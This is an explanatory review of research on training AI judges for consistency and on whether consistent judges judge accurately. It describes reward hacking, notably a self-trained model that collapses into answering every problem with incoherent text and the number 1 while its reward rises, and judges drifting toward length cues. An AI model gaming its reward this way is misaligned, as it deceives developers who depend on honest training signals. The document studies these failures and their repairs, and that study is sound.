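The judge picks the longer answer in half its runs and checks the reasoning in the other half, where it is right 70% of the time. The longer answer therefore gets 85% of the verdicts when it is better and 65% when it is worse, so it always wins the majority. Because training rewards agreement with the majority, going by length earns a reward every time, while checking the reasoning earns one only 54% of the time. Training pushes the judge towards length, and its accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. With correct labels, length would earn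 a reward 60% of the time and checking 70%, so training would push the judge towards checking.

The outcome depends on how often the judge goes by length before training. If it did so in only 20% of its runs, the majority would be right about every pair, and training on the majority vote would reward the same verdicts as training on correct labels. The tipping point is about 29%, so majority-vote training can improve one judge and narrow another that relies on length only slightly more often. Many AI judges respond to surface features, but how often those features decide a verdict varies by model and task.

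### An objective that any feature can satisfy

An earlier line of research ran into a similar problem. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find out what a language model knows without using labels. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model processes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimizes

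$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The hope was that few features other than knowledge would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both the consistency and confidence terms of the probe's loss. For example, if $h$ is 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, a probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms zero. So does a probe that always answers yes.

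The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. Probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Then the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

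These experiments put an unusually obvious distraction into the text. The researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result with a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions. The consistency objective didn't prevent the failures, but it may not have caused them. Two standard methods of grouping data that don't use the objective also picked up the added words. The probes found whatever feature was most prominent, and for a judge that feature could be length or formatting.

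### Locking in the majority verdict

Majority voting can narrow a judge even if the judge uses no surface cues. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of picking the better answer on 80% of pairs and a 30% chance on the other 20%. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If training makes the judge always give its more common verdict on each pair, accuracy rises to 80%, and two runs on the same pair always agree, up from 58% of the time. But on the 20% of pairs where the judge was usually wrong, accuracy falls from 30% to zero.

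Most developers would welcome this trade. If $h$ is the share of hard pairs, accuracy rises by $0.3 - 0.6h$, which is a gain as long as fewer than half the pairs are hard. But the remaining errors now repeat on every run. Before training, 38% of verdicts were wrong, but the developer could see from a seven-to-three split that a verdict was doubtful. After training, only 20% are wrong, but the judge gives the same wrong verdict every time. Even before training, agreement could not have identified the hard pairs, because two runs agreed 58% of the time on both kinds.

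*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general version of this argument. If training rewards a model's most likely answer to a question, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

That argument treats each question separately, but real training adjusts one set of parameters using many questions at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured this effect in models learning maths. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet by the paper's estimate the update as a whole made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. The effect of training on the other problems outweighed that of the wrong labels. In the judge example, accuracy on the hard fifth could therefore rise instead of falling to zero.

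Whether this happens depends on whether the wrong labels push the model in a common direction. As the batch grows, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from correct labels, approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of problems with a wrong majority answer. The terms $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the push from one wrong label and from one correct label, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far each kind of push points the same way across problems. If the errors have nothing in common, $\rho_e$ is zero and they cancel out, however many there are. If they share a direction, a larger batch can't remove them.

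The researchers tested this by deliberately corrupting correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction of training unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule changed it. The rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct, so every error favoured brevity. Rewards from a learned reward model, which tend to favour the same kind of response on every problem, also performed measurably worse than correct labels.

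In the five models the paper studied, majority-vote errors on maths problems were about as unrelated to each other as random errors. A judge that overrates length keeps making the same kind of mistake, so its errors probably have much more in common. This would explain how majority-vote training can work well for maths and still narrow a judge, but the paper did not test judges. Even in maths, majority-vote training matched training on correct labels only locally. When the researchers compared majority answers on new problems, the model trained on correct labels still did better.

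### One answer to every question

If a reward measures only agreement, a judge can get the maximum score by always picking the first answer or by giving every answer seven out of ten. Researchers call this a degenerate solution because it satisfies the objective without doing the task.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) showed that training can reach one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with almost the same majority-vote method as TTRL, but on large training sets. At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on correct answers.

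The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy there at first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As it fell, the reward jumped, because the model had learned an easier way to make its answers agree. After 1,200 steps, it answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

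The same method did not lead to collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of one competition. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which every sample received the same reward and training no longer changed the model. With a large training set, the model keeps encountering problems it answers inconsistently, and it can remove all of that inconsistency at once by giving the same answer to every problem.

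They tried three repairs:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels in advance.** Majority votes from the original model, taken once and never updated, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. For a judge, this would prevent drift but keep every mistake in the original votes.
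- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided a collapse for three full passes and did about as well as training on correct answers to the whole set. The researchers could pick these problems without labels, by how often the most common answer came up.

The last repair works better for maths than for judging. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to a maths problem, it can usually solve that problem. But a judge that nearly always prefers the same answer in a pair may just be responding to that answer's length, and the filter would still keep the pair.

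Later studies found the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes a study in which every reward based on a model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44% to 2.4%. ConsistRM's gains came after 320 training steps, so its results are weak evidence about longer training, although steps are not directly comparable between methods.

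*CoVerRL* (2026) explains that TTRL's rewards become less accurate because training makes a model's answers more alike. Fewer wrong answers then differ from a wrong majority, so TTRL gets fewer "lucky hits", in which it correctly denies a reward to a wrong answer even though the majority is also wrong. *CoVerRL* trains the model to check answers as well as produce them, so it can filter out some of the wrong majorities. Its rewards stayed accurate while TTRL's got worse.

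Other repairs bring in evidence from outside the model. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority vote selects a candidate answer, and a formal proof checker called Lean determines whether that answer earns a reward. About 84% of the answers that passed this check were correct, compared with 76% of those approved by an AI judge. But the proof check rejected more correct answers, 12% against the judge's 4%. Its errors came mostly from translating problems into formal language, not from the proofs. This approach needs a task in which correctness can be proved, and developers mainly use AI judges for tasks where it can't.

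Imperfect evidence can help too. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checking tool that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved. Using the tool to give some votes more weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected made the results worse.

Some repairs use only the model's own outputs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe one that checks whether answers agree across reworded questions and another that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. They conclude that such methods reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

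### What the usual safeguards leave open

Developers rarely train judges for consistency alone. The safeguards they usually add work well at preventing a judge from giving every answer the same verdict, but are weaker at preventing a gradual shift towards relying on surface features.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Rewards for wrong verdicts on the labelled items | Errors on other kinds of item, and biases in the labels |
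| Swapping the order of the answers | Always picking the first answer | Always picking the longer answer |
| A penalty for drifting from the starting model | Sudden, large changes | Heavier use of a cue the model already relies on |

A small number of labels can prevent a collapse if developers choose the right problems to label. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, labeling 20% of the problems was enough when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random.

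The drift penalty usually measures how improbable the trained model's outputs would have been for the original model, so it can discourage correcting errors. Suppose the original judge had a 30% chance of picking the better answer in a pair. Counting only the verdict, the penalty is $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36, for always picking the worse answer and $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.20, for always picking the better one. The penalty for correcting the judge's usual mistake is therefore more than three times the penalty for making it permanent.

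The penalty also has to be strong enough to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used a weak one, and the model still collapsed. But the measured drift rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall, so a developer could use it as a warning even without labels. This warning would be less useful for a judge that slowly gives length more weight, because each step changes only a few verdicts.

### The nearest tests on evaluators

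*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of consistency training in an evaluator. It trained one model to write questions about long documents, answer them, and verify whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. As verifier, the model gave eight yes-or-no verdicts on each answer and earned a reward for each verdict that matched the majority.

As a safeguard, SPELL trains the verifier mainly on cases where its majority vote agrees with a simple rule that checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the model's answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers after training with the full method, with a version that left out this check, and with a version that did not train the model on its verdicts at all.

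| Training of the verifier role | Financial reports (DocMath) | Frames | Three multi-step question sets | LongBench-v2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 48.2 | 61.4 | 32.6 | 46.8 |
| Consistency with the rule check | 45.8 | 46.7 | 63.1 | 33.2 | 47.2 |
| Consistency without the rule check | 46.6 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Training for consistency alone was worse than not training the verifier, while adding the check made it slightly better. Yang, Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong majority votes, which made the verifier less reliable. According to Yang, Fu and colleagues, errors can build up without the check until the verifier accepts every answer. SPELL rewards an answer if either the rule or the verifier accepts it, so if the verifier accepted everything, the reward would not favor any answer over another.

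The evidence is suggestive but limited. The average fell by only 1.1 points compared with no verifier training, mostly on the multi-step questions, and accuracy on financial reports went up. The scores in the table are also for the model's answers, not its verdicts. Because one model plays all three roles, training it as a verifier could have changed how it answers questions even if its verdicts stayed just as accurate. The experiment only switches consistency training on or off, so it can't show whether a smaller amount would have helped.

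Africa and Mani studied a model built to exploit its rewards. They varied, step by step, the share of labels from five consistency methods that they replaced with labels from other models. They concluded that labels from a weaker model may work better than labels from a stronger one. But replacing labels changes their source as well as the amount of consistency training, and the model they studied was not a judge.

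In a more recent experiment, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) trained a judge directly. They asked AI judges whether a conversation broke any of 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, presenting the rules all together and then one at a time. The verdicts often conflicted because the judges were more lenient when they saw all the rules at once. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI model said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

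The researchers then trained another judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdict on the full set of rules match the one implied by its separate verdicts. Conflicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5% of new conversations. To keep the judge from removing conflicts by changing its verdicts on individual rules, they used a version of the drift penalty that is especially severe when a model stops giving outputs it used to give. The judge changed only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules but 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set. It had not collapsed to a single verdict, and it wrote longer reasoning that seemed to examine each rule in more depth.

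Liao and colleagues did not measure whether the new verdicts were more accurate, because the guidelines have no answer key. They note that training the separate verdicts to match the full one would have been equally legitimate, and it would have reduced the same conflicts by making the judge more lenient. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which judges did better when assessing criteria one at a time, which supports the direction they chose. But checking rules separately also creates more chances for false alarms. If each of the 57 checks independently reported a false violation 2% of the time, 68% of faultless conversations would be flagged for at least one violation. A judge trained to match those checks would become more consistent by learning to repeat their false alarms.

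## Do consistent AI judges judge more accurately?

Existing AI judges that keep their verdict when the two answers swap positions are usually more accurate than those that don't. Repeating a verdict on an identical prompt is a much weaker sign of accuracy, and one judge that almost always does so is among the least accurate. Most of this evidence compares different judges, so it can help a developer choose one, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes when training makes a single judge more consistent.

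### A test of judges that needs no correct answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest evidence that consistency and accuracy are correlated. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 19,500 verdicts. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are close in quality.

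SAGE gives each judge two scores. The order-swap score is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. The ranking score is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The ranking score is meant to capture failures of transitivity, but it adds little to the order-swap score. Every pair that flips needs at least one change, and on the hard version these flips account for about 89% or more of the ranking score for every judge.

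Feng and colleagues compared 13 judges' SAGE scores with their error rates on two benchmarks that have correct answers. Less consistent judges tended to make more errors, with rank correlations of about 0.88 on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, and about 0.80 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one written to look appealing. The LLMBar result counts against the worry that consistent judges follow surface features, because a judge that consistently followed them would score well on SAGE and badly on LLMBar.

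The link between consistency and accuracy is partly arithmetic. If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap order, at most one of the two verdicts can be right. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict on 57% of the hard pairs, so it can't have been right more than about 71% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict on 25%, so it could have been right up to 87.5% of the time. Feng and colleagues make a similar argument for the ranking score, which sets a minimum number of errors. But that minimum can be zero even for a very bad judge. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score on SAGE, and so does one that calls every pair a tie.

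None of the 13 judges was that extreme, but a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 still allows smaller exceptions. For example, the small Qwen3-4B was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both versions of the test.

Feng and colleagues also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students. The students' verdicts changed with the order on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. On the hard pairs, only two of the 13 AI judges were clearly more consistent than the students. However, different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their figures include ordinary differences of opinion, whereas each AI judge was compared only with itself. A fair comparison would have the same person judge both orders. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks have no data on how often human annotators repeat their own verdicts.

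Noisy human labels also weaken the measured link between consistency and accuracy. Feng and colleagues cite human inconsistency as a reason to test judges without labels. But the claim that SAGE measures accuracy depends on its correlation with labelled benchmarks, so SAGE can't replace them entirely.

A judge can also be consistent in one way and not in another. Feng and colleagues checked how often a judge's separate scores for two answers agreed with its direct comparison of them. On the hard version, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last for consistency under order swaps but third on this check, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for order swaps but eighth here. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between the two kinds of consistency is 0.34 on the easy version and −0.34 on the hard one. With 13 judges, neither is clearly different from zero.

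### Repeating a verdict and surviving a swap

The same distinction helps explain the evidence against a link. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. Of the 16 judges tested for both repeatability and position bias, two were steady but position-biased, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the combination is possible but not typical. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of all, but it changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs in JudgeBench when the answers were swapped, and its agreement with the correct answers there was third lowest.

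Other judges were both repeatable and accurate. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly as repeatable as Qwen 3 8B. They changed only 2% of their verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped, and about 96% of their verdicts were correct.

Norman and colleagues' detailed results include 17 judges with consistency figures for both repetition and order swaps. The table shows the rank correlation, calculated from those results, between each kind of consistency and a judge's agreement with the benchmark's labels. MT-Bench's labels are experts' preferences between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench's labels mark which answer is correct.

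| Kind of consistency | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when the prompt repeats | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Same verdict when the answers trade places | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The order-swap figures are close to those from SAGE, although most of the judges are different. Repeatability did not predict accuracy on MT-Bench and predicted it only weakly on JudgeBench, where leaving out Qwen 3 8B would raise the correlation from 0.37 to 0.62. One reason may be that Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes even a weak judge give the same verdict each time, so repeatability reflects the setting more than the judge's grasp of the question.

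Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar mismatch when comparing two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-2, an old, weak model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people and both judges scored them from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score three times in a row on 97.3% of answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen. But Llama's scores differed from the human average by a mean of 27.7 points, while Qwen's differed by 18.6.

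Most of that gap comes from leniency, since Llama scored the answers 23 points too high on average and Qwen only 9.5. Llama's correlation with the human scores was also lower, at 0.28 against 0.34, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be chance. Llama's correlation hardly changed after Tiwari controlled for length, so length doesn't explain its weak result. Two judges are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a developer who picked the more repeatable judge could have ended up with the larger errors.

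### Twelve essay graders

The most thorough study of a single task is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which treats AI judges the way exam boards treat human markers. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, then had 12 judges score 2,377 essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English school essays from a public collection called ASAP, each marked by two trained people. One judge became unavailable partway through and has no English results.

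Sunkavalli measured consistency as dependability, which is the reliability of one judge's score averaged over one or more readings. On the ENEM essays, nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with one reading, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between readings came from the sampling temperature of 0.7. When Sunkavalli set it to zero, the cheaper judges reached a dependability of 0.90 to 1.00 with one reading.

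The judges' correlations with the human scores were much lower, from 0.47 to 0.56, and more readings could hardly have raised them. A judge with a dependability of 0.80 on one reading reaches 0.92 on three, so even unlimited readings would raise a correlation of 0.56 only to about 0.58. The three least dependable judges had slightly lower correlations, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.52 for the rest.

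These correlations probably understate how good the judges are, because the ENEM scores come from essay-correction websites and include only one score per essay. On the four sets of English essays, the best judge for each set correlated 0.51 to 0.69 with one of the trained markers, while the other marker correlated 0.62 to 0.77. The best judge had a higher correlation than the other marker on one set. Sunkavalli had also predicted that the judges' scores would be as close to a trained marker's as a second marker's were, but the best judge's scores were that close on only one set.

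The judges differed most in severity, meaning how harshly they mark overall. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained markers differed by about 1%.

Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both correlated 0.53 with the human scores, but one marked 40 points too low and the other 189. A developer who only wants to rank essays with one judge can ignore severity, but it matters a great deal if there is a pass mark or if the judge changes. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6, the average score on the same essays fell by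 133 points.

Some of the other predictions failed too:

- Correcting for severity did not change the ranking of the judges by more than chance would.
- Sunkavalli expected updates to change a judge's severity without affecting its agreement with people. Agreement changed as well in four of the five updates.
- The judges first seemed to show more halo, or spillover between marks, than trained markers. A later check with the same essays and scoring categories found no good evidence of this.

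### What calibration repaired

After the main study, Sunkavalli tested whether a small set of human-scored essays could be used to correct the judges' scores. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average error. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the judge's scale, and equipercentile equating matches the judge's score at each percentile to the human score at that percentile. The table shows the results with 100 human-scored essays. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, averaged over the judges. The pass and fail columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges, with a pass mark of 600.

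| Correction | Typical error (points) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Average error subtracted | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Calibration removed most of the false fails, but Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Calibrating with ten human-scored essays gave much of the gain, reducing the typical error to 167. Recalibrating after an update removed almost all of the false 133-point drop.

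The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced a typical error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did worse. With an average correlation of 0.52, the best possible straight-line correction would leave an error of about 154, and linear equating achieved this. Further improvement would require a judge that ranks the essays more as people do, or less noisy human scores.

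Subtracting one number also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on good and bad essays. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher on better essays, and on a third they were harsher on worse ones. Sunkavalli checked that this was not an artefact of noisy human marks by sorting the essays by one marker's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other marker's.

Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the halo effect in the judges' scores. Sunkavalli did not report whether those scores were also more accurate. All the judges had to give scores without first writing out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before scoring.

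### When a unanimous model is wrong

A developer may also want to know which of a judge's verdicts to trust, such as whether a unanimous verdict is more likely to be right than a six-to-four split. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Students on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, sampling each model 50 times per question. The maths questions came from AIME and the multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond.

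When a model agreed with itself more on a question, its majority answer was more likely to be correct. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 and were weakest for the largest and most consistent model. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, but its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level less often, in 62% of cases, but it was wrong in only 36% of them and was slightly more accurate overall.

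Ding found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers but was less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58% against 63%), a difference of only two or three answers out of 48. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions, which would make some correct answers count as confident errors.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. As with Qwen 3 8B, repeating a question with the options in the same order made the models look more certain than they were. Models from different companies also shared errors. On the 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as expected by chance.

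Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to find out why wrong answers attract so much agreement. They estimated the model's favourite answers to each question from other runs, then simulated independent votes with those same preferences. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in runs with a wrong majority on the science questions, and 59% to 78% on AIME. A fixed preference for a particular wrong answer is therefore enough to produce most of the wrong consensus, at least on multiple-choice questions. Taking more samples then measures that preference more precisely but doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

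Agreement can still save money. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a consensus appeared reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors. This works because the stopping rule only has to predict the result of the full vote, not whether that result is correct.

### Choosing a judge and training one

General ability can explain why judges that pick the same answer when the order is swapped are more accurate. A judge that understands both answers can tell which is better in either order, while one that doesn't will often choose by position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and how often swapping the order changed a judge's pick, across eight judges on LLMBar. Padding an answer with irrelevant text also swayed the more capable judges less. In this group, the more consistent judges relied less on surface features.

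But making a judge more consistent does not necessarily make it better at judging. Sunkavalli's judges gave steadier scores at temperature zero, but their severity changed by no more than 9 points in 1,000. In *When the Judge Changes*, taking the majority of five verdicts instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it mostly repeated the same errors. Training J1 to be right in both answer orders made its verdicts agree more often but did not improve its accuracy in a single order. Consistency and accuracy can also rise together within one model, as they did in ConsistRM.

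The SAGE results are therefore a good reason to use order swaps when choosing among judges that nobody has trained to pass them, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of training. Feng and colleagues tested six judges that developers had fine-tuned on preference data. Five were more consistent than the models they started from, with 21% to 35% fewer order-swap flips on the hard version. The researchers take this as evidence of better judgment. That is plausible, since the training data contained information about which answers were better, but the comparison measured only consistency.

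Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 35% of pairs, wrong in both on 15%, and changes its verdict on the remaining 50%. It is then right 60% of the time in a single order. Training that removes every flip gives it a perfect order-swap score, but its accuracy depends on how it settles the pairs that used to flip:

| How the judge settles those pairs | Share it gets right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
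| It checks the reasoning more carefully | 70% | 70% |
| It picks the longer answer, which is better half the time | 50% | 60% |
| It picks the longer answer, which is usually worse | 40% | 55% |

The cue-weighting model in the previous section suggests how training might lead to either rule. To find out which rule a judge has learned, a developer needs pairs of answers where the better one is known, including some where the longer answer is worse.

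## What do AI judges agree on?

When several AI judges give an answer the same high score, they may all have checked it and found it sound, or all have liked its formatting and confident tone. Recent experiments show that judges agree far more on which models are better than on which individual outputs are better, and that they overlook many small edits that change what a text claims. There is weaker evidence that most agreement between judges rests on surface features.

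### Agreement on models and on single outputs

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges mostly agree on surface features. They had 32 language models complete 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every output at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

The judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of about 0.99, but their scores for the outputs of a single model correlated only 0.72 on average. Song and colleagues warn that developers check judges on model rankings and then use their scores for single outputs as training rewards. The warning is sound, but averaging alone would produce a gap like this between the two correlations. If a judge's score for one output is typically off by 1.5 points, its average over 100 outputs is off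 by only 0.15, provided the errors are unrelated. The models' averages ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, so errors that small could hardly change the ranking. Averaging would not remove a preference for polish that all three judges shared.

The judges also agreed less about the outputs of better models. Their scores correlated at 0.81 on outputs from raw pretrained models and 0.76 on outputs from reasoning models. Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between model quality and judge agreement was −0.51. Song and colleagues conclude that judges fall back on surface features when an output has no obvious faults. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument, which says that shared surface features make judges agree more.

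A simpler explanation is that the answers varied less in quality, which lowers the correlation between judges just as it lowers Zhu's reliability coefficient. If the judges' errors stay the same size, a 14% narrower spread in quality is enough to lower a correlation from 0.81 to 0.76. Results for the weakest model in the study support this explanation. The judges agreed least about its outputs, which averaged 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1 and so could hardly vary in score. Song and colleagues report that scores bunch together among the better models, but they did not compare agreement at equal spreads.

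### Making judges recall what they know

Song and colleagues' main example is a pitch deck for an education start-up in China. They say the deck projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring, which China had banned companies from offering for profit in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional style. But the judges' longer comments in the paper's appendix describe a vocational education company that failed to explain how the ban affected it. That omission is a flaw, but a less serious one than proposing an illegal business.

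To test what the judges' agreement rested on, Song and colleagues made them recall relevant knowledge before scoring. In this method, Metacognitive Enhanced Rubric Generation (MERG), each judge takes four steps:

1. It writes down what it knows about this kind of text, including professional standards and common mistakes.
2. It lists biases that might affect its score, such as a preference for length, and ways to counter them.
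3. It writes a rubric with five criteria specific to the task.
4. It scores each criterion, citing evidence from the text, and checks whether the biases it listed influenced the scores.

The ordinary rubric for a Gothic horror story had criteria such as suspense and grammar, while MERG produced "Psychological Ambiguity" and "Restraint in Revelation." Claude's score for the pitch deck fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, but Gemini's was still 9.9.

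Song and colleagues applied MERG to the outputs of two of the 32 models. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for Qwen3-235B. By field, the correlation rose by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic writing, and fell by 0.06 on literature. Song and colleagues argue that a consensus based on real understanding would have survived, and that noise alone would have lowered agreement in every field.

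### Does the fall show that the consensus was shallow?

The comparison changes two things at once. In the ordinary condition, all three judges used the same checklist, but under MERG each judge wrote its own rubric. Two expert examiners will also disagree more if they write separate marking schemes than if they share one, because one may reward originality and the other structure. The table gives the average correlation between judges in Song and colleagues' follow-up tests, which show how much sharing a rubric matters.

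| What the judges used | DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Qwen3-235B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The same ordinary checklist | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MERG, with separate rubrics | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MERG, with shared names for the five criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| MERG, with one rubric written by Claude (Gemini and GPT only) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

When the judges shared only the names of the criteria (content, style, structure, language and creativity), their average correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.62. Song and colleagues attribute 62% of agreement to the structure of the rubric, which they calculate by dividing the increase by 0.62. The judges still wrote their own scoring criteria under those names, yet they agreed almost as much as with the ordinary checklist. Most of the fall in agreement under MERG therefore probably came from the separate rubrics, so the fall is weak evidence that the earlier consensus was shallow.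 Its size is also uncertain, because the paper reports correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for MERG in its main comparison but 0.22 and 0.25 in the follow-up.

Separate rubrics could also explain the differences between fields. Academic writing has more settled conventions than fiction, so judges that write their own rubrics for it are likely to write more similar ones. Some of the differences could also be noise, because each field had only 12 to 19 tasks. With that many tasks, a single correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.15 to 0.19, though averaging over several pairs of judges would reduce it somewhat.

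Individual cases support Song and colleagues' argument better than the averages do. Under MERG, Claude and GPT flagged a draft patent's misuse of a cryptographic technique, while Gemini gave the draft 10. Claude gave 3.0 to an outline submitted in place of a story, and Gemini gave it 9.7. All three judges gave a financial report with made-up figures between 4.5 and 4.7, and all cited those figures. So judges can miss serious faults in polished writing, but they can also agree because they found the same fault. The study had no human ratings, however, and Song and colleagues acknowledge they can't say which method was more accurate.

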